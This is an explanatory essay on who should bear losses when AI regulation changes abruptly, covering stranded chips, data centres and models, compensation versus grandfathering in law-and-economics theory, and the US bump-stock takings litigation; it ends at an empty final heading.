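# Compensation, Exemption or Nothing: Who Bears the Loss When AI Rules Change Abruptly

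## What a rule change can destroy, and the ways to respond

In November 2026 voters in Trenton, Ohio, barred data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts of power. The developer Prologis, which says it had already put more than $42 million into a 250-megawatt project with the city's approval, sued on 12 November (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*).

Almost every new rule changes the value of something that people bought or built under the old one. Transition policy is the choice of how the new rule treats those earlier investments, and transition relief is anything that softens the loss, such as a payment, an exemption or a delay. In *Transition Policy*, the legal scholar Kaplow (2003) examined this choice in taxation, land seizure, trade, deregulation and public spending. Even a rule that applies only to the future can affect earlier investments.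 In Kaplow's example, an investment pays off evenly over thirty years and a tax rule changes after the first year, so the change affects twenty-nine years of return. A stranded asset is one that loses much of its value before the end of its expected life, here because a rule changed. An incumbent is a firm that invested before the change.

The sums at stake in AI are large and recent. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion of it in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports estimates from the research firm TrendForce, which puts spending by nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, at $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027. Some of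 this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter.

### The assets at risk

Most of the money goes on short-lived equipment. Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors that about 65% of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking gear, which it expects to last six years. Microsoft spent $41 billion in the quarter to June, two-thirds of it on short-lived assets, mainly processors (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

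Estimates differ on how fast accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, lose value. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years, while companies spread the cost over five to six. An estimate that Fortune (2026) reported in April puts it at about three years, based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which earned $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. Companies also disagree with each other. In January 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own estimate to five and a half. Amazon cited the pace of AI development in its filing, which is reproduced in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*.

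Events in 2026 have favoured the longer estimates. Nvidia's finance chief said that H100 rents had risen 20% since the start of the year and rents for the older A100 15% (24/7 Wall St., *What Nvidia's CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand*, 2026). The cloud firm CoreWeave has rented out A100s, a 2020 chip, under contracts that run into 2029 (Tom's Hardware, *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*). The chips also wear out slowly. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, found that cloud firms had retired earlier generations at seven to nine years, and that one research cluster replaced fewer than 1% of its A100s and H100s a year. Signed contracts are better evidence than profit projections, but these were signed during a shortage that may not last.

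When a rule bans one use of an accelerator, another use is usually still lawful. David Bader, a data scientist, estimates in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) that a chip is good for training new models for 18 to 24 months, after which it can still run finished ones for users. A ban that covered only training would therefore end a use that the chip would soon have lost anyway. A rule change can hurt unsold inventory more, because the maker may have designed it for one market. Nvidia's H20, built mainly for China, lost most of its market when the US government began requiring an export licence in April 2025.

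Buildings lose value far more slowly. Alphabet gives its data centres useful lives of seven to 40 years, and in July 2026 Microsoft raised the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, according to CFO Dive. If a rule restricts AI, the owner can use the building for ordinary cloud servers, though probably at a lower rent. If a rule restricts the site's power draw, as Trenton's does, the owner is left with industrial land or a data centre a tenth of the planned size. A long-term power contract may keep much of its value if its holder can resell the electricity.

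Trained models do not wear out, but competition reduces what they can earn. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compared eleven open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, with eight closed ones. At a comparable level of ability, the cheapest open model completed a task for about a fifth of the closed model's cost. A company that may no longer sell a model to the public might still use it internally or sell it abroad. Secret training data, by contrast, can keep its value for as long as rivals lack it. A rule that forces publication ends that advantage immediately and permanently, though the owner can still train on the data.

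A product already in use depends on its customers staying. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Microsoft offers 11,000 models through its cloud and has seen a fivefold rise in customers who build with more than one supplier. A product can therefore lose its users quickly even if the law doesn't change. If a rule does restrict a product, the maker can often alter it to comply, or withdraw it from one country and keep selling it elsewhere.

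Purchase commitments are debts to suppliers, and they can outlast the plans that justified them. Alphabet had $924 billion of them at the end of September 2026, plus $152 billion in leases not yet begun and other obligations. Some run past 2031, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. The purchase commitments, which stood at $811 billion in June, cover chips, data centres, power, inventory and content licences, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速* (2026). Data-centre leases in the United States have traditionally run for 10 to 15 years, but AI tenants now want shorter terms, closer to the life of the chips, according to the rating agency Moody's in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). Shorter leases move part of the risk to the landlord. A buyer or tenant that no longer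 needs what it contracted for because of a new rule can take delivery and resell, or pay to get out.

### Measuring the loss

The same measure works for all of these assets:

Loss = value under the old rule − value in the best use still allowed

If a cluster of accelerators costs $10 billion and its value falls in a straight line to zero over five years, it is worth $6 billion after two years. If a new rule then bans training, and the chips keep 70% of their value for running models, the best remaining use, counting resale as a use, is worth $4.2 billion and the owner loses $1.8 billion. If the rule bans every use and the owner can't resell any of the chips, the loss is the whole $6 billion.

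The $1.8 billion estimate depends heavily on the 70% figure. On Bader's estimate, a two-year-old cluster has already done most of the training it will ever do, so a training ban would cost its owner much less. But the loss could also be larger if the owner has trouble reselling the hardware. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *The Second Contract* that operators rarely move installed racks, and that the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two other cloud firms forbid them to sell their chips in the ordinary course of business. An owner in that position may need its lenders' consent to sell at all.

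Kaplow stresses that changes in law create gains as readily as losses. A limit on new data centres, for example, may raise the rent that existing ones earn. If it does, a company that owns both a blocked site and a running one has lost less overall than it lost on the blocked site.

"Value" has several meanings, and the size of the loss depends on which one is used. Book value is the purchase price minus the depreciation charged so far, so it depends on an accounting choice. If the owner of the $10 billion cluster had assumed a six-year life, its book value after two years would be $6.7 billion and the training ban would cost $2 billion. With a three-year life, the same chips would have a book value of $3.3 billion and the ban would cost $1 billion. Meta cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.9 billion just by lengthening its assumed server life, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life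 Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

Market value is what a buyer would pay, which comes closer to what the owner has lost. It can rise while book value falls, as it did for many chips in 2026. It is also hard to observe. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions priced an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Market prices also move before a rule does. If investors see a one-in-four chance of the training ban, the cluster's price has already dropped by about $450 million, and comparing prices just before and just after enactment will capture only $1.35 billion of the $1.8 billion loss. So "value under the old rule" has to mean what the asset would be worth if the old rule were certain to stay.

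Lost profit is the income the owner expected and will not now receive. It can extend far beyond the assets that exist when the rule changes, because it may include profit from goods that nobody has made yet. NVIDIA (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase obligations after the licence requirement. It also reported $2.5 billion of H20 sales that it could not ship that quarter and forecast about $8 billion of lost revenue for the next. The last two figures are revenue, so the cost of making the chips would have to be subtracted to calculate lost profit. An owner also cannot properly add lost profit to lost market value for the same machine, because a buyer's price already reflects the profit the buyer expects to make.

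Any of these figures can include losses that the rule did not cause. The cluster in the example would lose $2 billion of value a year even if the rule never changed. Suppose its owner waits a year after the training ban and finds that the chips' value has fallen by $3.2 billion, from $6 billion to $2.8 billion. Of that fall, $2 billion would have happened anyway. The remaining $1.2 billion, plus $600 million of training use missed during the year, makes up the $1.8 billion loss that the rule caused. Nobody proposes to compensate the owner for the $2 billion, which is the ordinary result of better chips and cheaper rivals. Separating the two losses is hard in practice because it requires a forecast of what the asset would have earned without the rule change. Six months before rents recovered in the spring of 2026, most market observers expected them to fall steeply and without pause, according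 to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. An official who based a payment on that forecast would have set it too low.

### The available responses

Governments can leave the loss with whoever suffers it, move it to taxpayers, or shrink it by weakening or postponing the rule. They can also apply the rule retroactively. The table shows the main choices for the two-year-old cluster and the ban on training, assuming that training accounts for $600 million of the cluster's value in each of its three remaining years.

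| Response | What the government does | Loss left with the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Full payment | Applies the ban at once and pays the whole loss | None |
| Partial payment | Applies the ban at once and pays a share, here half | $0.9 billion |
| Grandfathering | Exempts existing clusters, for a time or for good | None, and possibly a gain |
| Delay | Starts the ban later, here after one year | $1.2 billion |
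| Phase-in | Tightens the ban in steps, here half in the first year and all of it from the second | $1.5 billion |
| Buyout | Agrees a price with the owner for closing or handing over the cluster | None if the owner bargains well |
| No relief | Applies the ban at once and pays nothing | $1.8 billion |
| Retroactive application | Applies the ban at once and also charges for past training | More than $1.8 billion |

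A buyout differs from compensation because the owner may refuse it, so the price can exceed the loss. Retroactive application here means applying a rule to conduct that ended before the rule existed. Kaplow gives the example of charging firms for disposing of materials before the law treated them as hazardous.

Two responses that leave the owner equally well off can have very different effects on everyone else. If a government bans a dangerous product and pays the makers, production stops immediately. Kaplow observes that if it grandfathers them instead, they keep producing and may end up richer than before, because the ban keeps new competitors out. Delay also lets the harm continue, and it encourages newcomers to invest quickly before the deadline. Kaplow therefore ranks payment above grandfathering, and grandfathering above delay, when each gives the same relief from a good rule. A weaker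 rule that starts immediately will often do better than a full rule that starts late, since the last steps of a restriction tend to bring the least benefit.

How much a delay helps an owner depends on the asset's remaining life. A three-year delay would spare the owner of the two-year-old cluster the entire loss, because the chips would have reached the end of their assumed life. For a two-year-old building with a 25-year life, the same delay covers only about 13% of the remaining life. A single start date can therefore help a company that owns its chips and rents its halls far more than it helps the landlord.

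Governments seldom pay for losses caused by rule changes. The main exception is a taking, meaning government action that the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows only with just compensation. Outside takings, Kaplow found that payment is rare but grandfathering, delays and phase-ins are common. New tax rules often apply only to the future, while courts generally apply their new rulings to past behaviour as well. People who lose from a shift in public spending usually bear the loss unless they lobby successfully for relief.

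## The economic argument over paying for legal change

Lawyers and economists have argued since the 1960s about whether governments should pay for such losses more often. The argument began with land, but *Regulatory Takings* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) points out that, to an economist, seizing property and restricting its use differ only in degree, because both reduce its value to the owner. The same reasoning applies to a banned chip or a blocked data centre.

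### Michelman, Graetz and Kaplow

Michelman (1967), in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, compared two costs. Settlement costs are the time, effort and resources needed to agree on compensation with the affected owner and everyone with a similar claim. Demoralisation costs are the distress of uncompensated losers, plus the production that society loses when they and worried onlookers work and invest less. He argued that a utilitarian would pay compensation whenever demoralisation costs exceed settlement costs. If each of these costs exceeds the rule's net benefit, the government should drop the rule.

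Suppose a rule brings net benefits of $5 billion, and leaving the losers unpaid would cost $2 billion in demoralisation. The government should enact the rule and pay the losers if settling their claims costs $0.5 billion. If settling costs $3 billion, it should still enact the rule but pay nothing.

Nobody can observe demoralisation directly, and owners would have reason to exaggerate it, so Michelman looked for signs of it. He considered a claim stronger when the loss is large, unusual and easy to measure, when the rule's benefits are doubtful, and when the losers had too little influence to win some concession while lawmakers were drafting it. He argued that a loss imposed by a majority discourages people more than an earthquake does because a majority can choose its victims and target them again, though he admitted that this was an assumption about psychology.

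In *Retroactivity Revisited* (1985), which restates conclusions he first published in 1977, Graetz rejected the idea that owners deserve protection because they expected the law to stay the same. He argued that people expect relief largely because Congress has usually given it, so the expectation cannot justify it. Markets are unpredictable too, and nobody calls it inefficient when investors lose money because tastes change. Relief also stops at an arbitrary point. *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance* (Hasen, 2010) repeats an example from the 1977 article in which Congress ends a tax break for buying machinery. Congress might exempt firms that have already bought machines, but nobody suggests protecting the manufacturers who built factories to supply them.

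Graetz considers the size of the loss most important. He would often soften very large losses with a delay or a phase-in rather than by grandfathering, which postpones the benefits of reform and may exempt more than necessary. Kaplow prefers grandfathering to a delay or phase-in, but only when both approaches give equal relief.

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), Kaplow extended the argument to all legal change. A firm that might lose its investment to a new law is in much the same position as one that might lose it to a new competitor, and governments normally leave the second firm to manage that risk itself. Kaplow's 2003 paper used the example of floods. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much beside rivers, because they keep the gains from building there without bearing the losses. Similarly, if it compensates the makers of products that turn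 out to be dangerous, firms will make too many such products. On this view, the fear of an uncompensated ban is useful because it discourages a product in proportion to the chance that the product is harmful.

The same logic can justify charging firms for past harm. If a product was dangerous all along and regulators have only just found out, a ban that starts today doesn't make the maker pay for the harm already done. Kaplow argues that firms would invest the right amount only if they expected to pay for that harm too. He does not extend this to products that become harmful later. If a product becomes a problem only because it interferes with a newer technology, a ban from the date the interference begins is enough.

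### The overinvestment result in numbers

Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, analysed land that the government might take for a project. They found that if the government's decision does not depend on how owners use the land, it is efficient to pay them nothing and inefficient to compensate them in full.

A simple example shows why. A firm can invest any amount I, in billions of dollars, in a plant that returns 20√I. Because of the square root, each extra billion adds less than the one before. There is a 20% chance that regulators will discover a danger and ban the plant, which makes it worthless. The ban is a good one, since running the plant would do more harm than the plant earns. The expected return is then 0.8 × 20√I, or 16√I, and society's expected gain is:

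Surplus = 16√I − I

The surplus is largest when the last dollar invested brings in one dollar of expected return. That happens at I = 64, where the surplus is 128 − 64 = 64. A firm that will get nothing after a ban makes the same calculation, so it invests $64 billion.

Now suppose the government promises to pay the plant's full value if it imposes a ban. The firm receives 20√I either way, so it maximises 20√I − I and invests $100 billion. The extra $36 billion raises the plant's return from $160 billion to $200 billion only if no ban comes, so the expected return on that extra spending is $32 billion. Society's surplus falls by $4 billion, to $60 billion. The firm still gains from the extra spending because taxpayers bear the expected loss on it.

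| Payment if the ban comes | What the firm maximises | Investment ($bn) | Expected cost to taxpayers ($bn) | Expected social surplus ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16√I − I | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Half the lost value | 18√I − I | 81 | 18 | 63 |
| All the lost value | 20√I − I | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| The sum originally invested | 16√I − 0.8I | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| A fixed $160 billion | 16√I − I + 32 | 64 | 32 | 64 |

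If the government repays only what the firm spent, rather than the value it lost, taxpayers pay half as much but the firm still invests $100 billion. The firm earns a return in only 80% of cases, but it also bears the cost in only 80% of cases, so the chance of a ban doesn't affect how much it invests.

Paying half the lost value leads the firm to invest too much, at $81 billion, and private insurance for the other half would not correct this because a fair premium would reflect only the insurer's share of the risk. Still, half payment costs society only $1 billion in lost surplus, a quarter of what full payment costs. If half payment prevents most of the demoralisation, Michelman's test could favour it despite the overinvestment.

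A fixed sum avoids the distortion because the firm gets the same amount whatever it builds. A payment of $160 billion exactly covers the value of an efficiently sized plant. But deciding who qualifies is difficult. If the sum goes to anyone who might have built a plant, the claims will have no clear limit, and if it goes only to firms that have built one, some will build just to qualify.

In this example, compensation changes who gets the money far more than it changes the total. Full payment raises the firm's expected profit from $64 billion to $100 billion, while society loses $4 billion. But the waste grows quickly as a ban becomes more likely. If the chance of a ban is 50%, the best investment is $25 billion and the surplus is also $25 billion. A firm that expects full payment still invests $100 billion, which reduces the surplus to zero.

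Whether compensation distorts investment also depends on how the government funds it. According to *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, there is no distortion once landowners take into account the property taxes that pay for compensation. In the example, a levy of 4√I on the plant would cover the expected cost of full compensation and bring the firm's investment back to $64 billion. But this works only if each firm's levy rises with its own investment, as an insurance premium would. If income taxpayers in general fund the compensation, the firm bears almost none of the cost of building too much.

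### Testing the assumptions

The example treats the 20% chance of a ban as fixed, but a government that never pays may regulate too readily because the losses fall on someone else. Kaplow replies that governments do not collect the benefits of their rules either, so one that had to pay all the costs might regulate too little. Owners' losses are also usually concentrated, which makes it easier for them to organise. Compensation would spread the cost thinly across taxpayers, which might lead to more takings. The little evidence he cites, however, suggests that having to pay does restrain governments. A 1979 study by Cordes and Weisbrod found that federal highway money tended to shift towards states with lower compensation requirements.

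Even a small effect of this kind could change which policy is better. Suppose that never paying raises the chance of a ban from 20% to 23%, and that the extra bans do no good. Firms would then invest about $59 billion and the surplus would be about $59 billion, slightly less than the surplus under full compensation with a 20% risk. If paying instead makes governments more likely to impose bans, the case against compensation becomes much stronger. How governments respond can therefore matter more than how much firms overinvest, but it is the part of the theory with the least evidence. Kaplow describes his treatment of government behaviour as largely suggestive.

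He is also wary of paying to reduce opposition to reform. Compensation may, for example, persuade holders of valuable licences to accept deregulation, but it is likely to go to the most influential losers, whether the reform is good or bad. Firms that expect a payment when a favourable law ends also have more reason to lobby for such a law.

The owner's choices may also affect the rule, and Blume and colleagues found that in that case neither full compensation nor no compensation is generally efficient. Miceli and Segerson give the example of a landowner who cuts down a forest early to stop officials from declaring it a protected habitat. An AI company might instead build so much that a ban becomes too costly to impose.

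Another objection concerns promises the government makes to attract investment. Logue (1996) argues in *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity, and the Benefits of Government Precommitment* that a tax break offered for this purpose is much like a contract, and that the government should guarantee to grandfather those who responded to it. Otherwise investors will discount the tax break for the risk of repeal. If they see a 20% chance that Congress will cancel a $100 subsidy before paying it, they will value the offer at $80, and Congress will have to promise $125 to match the effect of a guaranteed $100.

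Kaplow replies that a government that wants to bind itself can sign a contract or pay the subsidy at the start. When it passes an ordinary law instead, investors know that a later legislature may repeal it. He also rejects the idea that a more expensive subsidy proves anything, because the goal is for firms to invest the right amount, and they should take into account that the reason for the subsidy may disappear. He does agree that investors should not have to worry about some government actions. Firms that expect the state to seize dangerous assets will buy fewer of them, which is desirable, but firms that expect it to seize capital in general will invest less in everything.

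Logue's argument covers only part of what AI companies stand to lose. It supports protecting a data centre's tax break from early repeal if the state offered the break to attract the project. It does not clearly support protecting the data centre from a new safety rule, because a tax break is not a promise that the activity will stay legal. Companies have an even weaker claim to protection for most chips and models, which the law merely allowed them to buy or build.

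Kaplow's comparison with market risk also assumes that owners can spread legal risk. Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, point out that private insurance against legal change does not exist, and argue that this is mainly because insurers cannot work out what to charge. They conclude that governments should sometimes provide relief, with the legislature often deciding whether to offer it and an independent agency deciding its form and recipients.

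Kaplow replies that large companies with many shareholders hardly need insurance, because each shareholder can own a little of everything. This is convincing for Alphabet or Microsoft, but much less so for a start-up or a landlord whose wealth is in one site. Even for them, the lack of insurance is not a good reason for free compensation, because compulsory insurance with a premium that rises with the investment would protect them without encouraging them to build too much. The government would, however, have to find a way to price the risk, which insurers could not do.

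Firms also have to predict the coming rule roughly right. In *Legal Transitions*, Adler imagines a regulator who expects to revise a list of banned foods and drugs. Companies that fear penalties for past sales will try to predict the next list, but even rational companies may weigh the evidence differently from the regulator and withdraw the wrong products. Adler is comparing retroactive rules with prospective ones, but the problem also affects the choice between compensating firms and not compensating them. In the example, a firm that puts the chance of a ban at 50% when it is really 20% will invest only $25 billion without compensation, producing a surplus of $55 billion rather than the $60 billion under full compensation. A firm that sees no risk will invest $100 billion whether or not it expects compensation. Refusing compensation therefore produces a larger surplus than full compensation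 only if the firm's estimate is above zero and below 40%.

A final argument for relief is that the new rule may be a mistake. Kaplow replies that if a ban will make equipment worthless, it is better to have built less of it, even if the ban is foolish. He adds that governments may still be right more often than not, and that a government able to identify its bad rules and grant relief from them could instead not enact them. These points are stronger against payment than against exemption. If the ban in the example is pointless, the surplus is $60 billion if the firm is paid, because the plant still closes, and $100 billion if the plant is exempted, because it keeps running. If the ban is justified, however, the exemption lets the harm continue. So the less confident a government is in its rule, the stronger the case for exemption, though a government with serious doubts should also consider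 whether to adopt the rule at all.

### Shavell's case for exempting existing equipment

In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, Shavell (2008) defends some exemptions without relying on fairness or expectations. In his example, a factory installed a smoke scrubber five years ago to meet the rules of the time, and a better and cheaper scrubber is now available. A new factory should install the new one. The old factory's scrubber already prevents much of the pollution, so replacing it would bring only the extra reduction, at the full cost of new equipment and refitting.

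Replacing the security equipment in an existing data centre could cost more than the harm it prevents, even if the same equipment is worth installing at a new site. Suppose a breach would cause $100 million of expected harm over the life of an unprotected site. The equipment at existing sites prevents $80 million of it, while a new system would prevent $90 million and cost $30 million. At a new site, society would spend $30 million to avoid $90 million of harm, but at an existing site the same spending would avoid only another $10 million. A government that makes every site upgrade therefore wastes $20 million on each old one.

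The reasoning sometimes applies to a ban. If a plant costs $64 billion to build, returns $160 billion and does $120 billion of harm, nobody should build another, because society would lose $24 billion. But once the plant exists, the $64 billion is already spent, and running the plant brings a net gain of $40 billion. The owner's lost profit counts only as part of what society would lose by closing the plant. If the harm were $170 billion instead, the plant should close however much the owner spent on it.

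Shavell's argument for exemptions applies only when the earlier precaution is durable. A company that must inspect its tanks more often pays for each new inspection whatever it did last year, so it has no claim to an exemption. Much AI safety work recurs in the same way, including testing models before release and watching how people use them. The argument also fails if the old equipment prevents little of the harm. If it had prevented only $20 million of the expected $100 million, the new system would be worth installing everywhere.

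Exemptions are unnecessary under strict liability, where a company pays for all the harm it causes, because its owner already has reason to weigh the cost of upgrading against the harm that upgrading would prevent. Where an exemption is justified, it should last no longer than the equipment that justified it. Shavell criticises the long exemptions for old American power plants, which let owners maintain and substantially modify highly polluting plants without losing the exemption.

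Shavell presents this as a correction to Graetz and Kaplow, whose general case against grandfathering, he says, holds only under strict liability. They disagree partly because they start from different questions. Kaplow mostly assumes that lawmakers have already chosen the best rule and asks whether to soften the owner's loss, while Shavell asks what the best rule for old equipment is. A law that demanded less of existing sites because upgrading them would achieve little could satisfy both.

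### A developer that warned of the risk

Suppose an AI developer says publicly that models above a certain level of ability may prove too dangerous to use, builds one anyway and then loses it to a ban. On Kaplow's reasoning, this developer has the weakest case for relief. It knew more about the danger than investors or regulators did, and refusing relief is meant to make firms act on such knowledge. If it correctly put the chance of a ban at 50%, it should have invested $25 billion under the example's assumptions, and a promise of full compensation would have led it to invest four times as much. If the model was doing harm before the ban, Kaplow's argument for retroactive charges also applies.

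But denying relief only to companies that had issued warnings would be a mistake, because the others would learn to keep quiet. Kaplow's policy avoids this by paying nobody. A government that does offer relief could avoid it by basing its decisions on what any competent developer should have known.

Under Michelman's test, the company's warning probably weakens its claim to compensation. Other investors are less likely to be alarmed by a loss that the company itself predicted, especially if it helped shape the rule. But if lawmakers singled the company out because it had spoken up, others would have good reason to worry, and the case for compensation would be stronger than if the company had said nothing.

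In Graetz's view, the warning should matter little, because an owner's expectations do not settle what the owner is due. A very large loss could still justify a phase-in. Logue would ask whether the government had promised anything to attract the investment. If it had, it would still have to keep that promise despite the developer's doubts about the technology.

Adler's argument gives the developer its best defence, because predicting a danger is not the same as predicting the rule that follows. A company could sensibly prepare for licensing and still lose everything to an outright ban. And if it had acted on its warning by installing durable safeguards, Shavell's reasoning could excuse it from replacing them when a later rule requires slightly better ones.

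## The US bump-stock ban: when the Constitution requires payment for banned goods

In December 2018 the US government gave owners of bump stocks 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, and offered no payment. A bump stock replaces the part of a rifle that rests against the shoulder. It lets the gun slide back and forth with the recoil, so the trigger keeps bumping the shooter's finger and a semi-automatic rifle fires almost like a machine gun. In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas had used rifles fitted with them to kill 58 people and wound about 500.

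Some owners complied and then sued for compensation. Their cases involve most of the tests that American judges use to decide whether a new rule is a taking.

### Ninety days to comply

The devices had been legal to buy, and between 2008 and 2017 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued ten letters stating that various bump stocks were not machine guns. Congress had banned new machine guns in 1986, and ATF's 2018 rule, *Bump-Stock-Type Devices*, extended that ban to bump stocks by reinterpreting the legal definition of a machine gun. In the rule, ATF estimated that the public held 280,000 to 520,000 bump stocks. It put the lost property at $102.5 million and the lost future production and sales at $198.9 million.

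Commenters asked ATF to pay the owners or exempt existing devices. ATF replied that only Congress could offer money, and that the 1986 law gave the agency no power to exempt anything.

In 1986, by contrast, Congress let people keep the machine guns they already lawfully owned. It did so partly to avoid a large compensation bill, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026). Because the supply was fixed, the price of the exempt guns rose steadily. According to ATF, this encouraged inventors to design devices that imitated automatic fire without meeting the legal definition. The 1986 exemption therefore helped create the market for bump stocks, which the government banned in 2018.

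### Why the owners lost in 2021

The owners sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States. In 2019 the court dismissed two of the cases under the police power, the government's general authority to protect health and safety. In the classic precedent, *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer's buildings lost most of their value when Kansas banned making and selling alcohol. The Supreme Court held that a state need not pay owners when it stops them from using property in a way that injures the community. ATF had relied on *Mugler* in its rule, along with a 1928 case in which Virginia ordered owners to destroy cedar trees that could spread disease to nearby apple orchards.

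The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these claims, upheld the dismissals but declined to rely on the police power. It explained in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021) that the Fifth Amendment allows takings only for "public use", which the Supreme Court has said extends as far as the police power does. If a police-power purpose meant that no taking had occurred, the government would seemingly never have to pay compensation. One of the three judges, Evan Wallach, would have rejected the claim on police-power grounds.

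The majority ruled instead that the owners had never held the right they claimed to have lost. The 1986 ban was older than any of the bump stocks, and the owners had accepted, for the purposes of their claim, that ATF was now reading it correctly. On that assumption, the ban had always limited their ownership. The Federal Circuit decided the companion case, *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2021), on the same day and for the same reasons. ATF's letters did not help the owners, because ATF had warned in its public handbook that it could change any classification it later found to be wrong.

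This reasoning does not extend to broad laws that let an agency regulate in the future. The Federal Circuit stressed that the 1986 ban defined the forbidden devices by how they physically work, and broad laws do not limit ownership in the same way.

### The claims after *Cargill*

In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), a separate challenge to the rule's legality, the Supreme Court held that a bump stock is not a machine gun, because the rifle still fires only one shot each time the trigger functions. The ruling removed the assumption on which the owners had lost their case, and the Court of Federal Claims reopened it three months later.

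The government could still argue that, if ATF had no power to make the rule, the rule was not an authorised act for which the United States owes compensation. The Federal Circuit had largely ruled out this argument in August 2024, in a case about a pandemic eviction ban. Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing in Takings Case on Eviction Moratorium* recounts how landlords sued for payment after the Supreme Court struck the ban down. The appeals court let them proceed and in June 2025 refused to reconsider. A concurring opinion in the Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025) nevertheless warned that the question would stay open until the Supreme Court settled it.

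Oddly, the bump-stock owners may receive money because the rule was unlawful, but would have received nothing if ATF had been right that the 1986 ban covered bump stocks. A ruling that unlawful rules do not require compensation would have been harsher, because these owners would then have received nothing whether the rule was valid or not.

The largest claim comes from Slide Fire, the leading manufacturer, which says it destroyed more than 85,000 bump stocks worth $350 to $1,200 each, or about $30 million to $102 million in total. ATF estimated that all the devices in public hands were worth about the higher figure. If the public held 520,000, ATF's estimate implies roughly $200 a device, which would value the devices Slide Fire destroyed at about $17 million.

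In June 2026 the U.S. Court of Federal Claims allowed this claim to proceed as a physical taking, the easiest kind of takings claim to win. The main precedent for goods is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes possession of goods, just as it must for land. The case concerned a federal programme that required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government without payment.

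The government argued that it had not taken the bump stocks, since owners could destroy them instead of handing them over. The Court of Federal Claims rejected that argument because the order carried criminal penalties. Other judges may disagree. In 2020 a different federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, rejected a claim against Maryland's bump-stock ban, partly because the state had not required owners to hand them over to anyone.

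Nobody has yet won a final judgment for payment. On 27 August 2026, more than seven years after the ban took effect, a Federal Circuit panel dismissed an appeal by some of the owners as premature because claims were still pending in the lower court (*The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026)).

### Rules that leave the property with its owner

Most regulation lets people keep their property but restricts what they may do with it. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders had legally acquired objects made with eagle feathers before federal law banned selling them. The Supreme Court refused compensation. The traders had lost the most profitable use of the objects, but they could still keep them, give them away or charge people to see them.

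If ATF had banned only the sale of bump stocks, *Andrus* would probably have defeated most claims for compensation. The law treats a sales ban very differently from an order to destroy the devices, even though a dealer with a warehouse of unsold devices loses nearly the same amount under either.

*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) created an exception for total losses. David Lucas had bought two beachfront lots to build houses on, and the state then banned building there. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay the owner when a rule ends all economically beneficial use of land, unless existing principles of property or nuisance law already prohibited that use. In a later case, the court said that a 95% fall in value would not qualify.

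Courts have not settled whether *Lucas* covers anything except land. The opinion warned that owners should expect that new regulation might make their goods worthless. But in June 2026 the U.S. Court of Federal Claims applied the test to Slide Fire's patents, reasoning that the rule had permanently barred the company from using them at all. This was an early ruling by a trial judge, and the law on patents is also in doubt. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, cites a 2006 decision in which the Federal Circuit refused to let patent holders bring a constitutional claim against the government for infringement.

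For almost everything else, courts use the three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower above it and the city's landmark law stopped them. Judges consider:

- the economic impact on the owner;
- how far the rule interferes with investment-backed expectations, meaning what the owner could reasonably count on when investing;
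- the character of the government's action, where something close to a physical invasion counts for more than a general adjustment of benefits and burdens.

The terminal's owners lost, as most claimants do under this test. The Supreme Court pointed to earlier cases in which owners had lost 75% and 87.5% of their property's value and received no compensation. But the court has never explained how to weigh the factors. Doremus notes in *Takings and Transitions* (2003) that a lack of investment-backed expectations has decided some cases and made no difference in others.

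The percentage lost also depends on what counts as the whole property. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), a family owned two adjoining riverside lots and could not sell one separately. The Supreme Court treated the lots as one property, which had lost less than 10% of its value. The lot they could not sell would have lost most of its value if considered alone. To decide whether to combine the lots, the court considered how local law treated the land, its physical characteristics, and whether the restriction on one lot made the other more valuable.

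### What a winning owner receives

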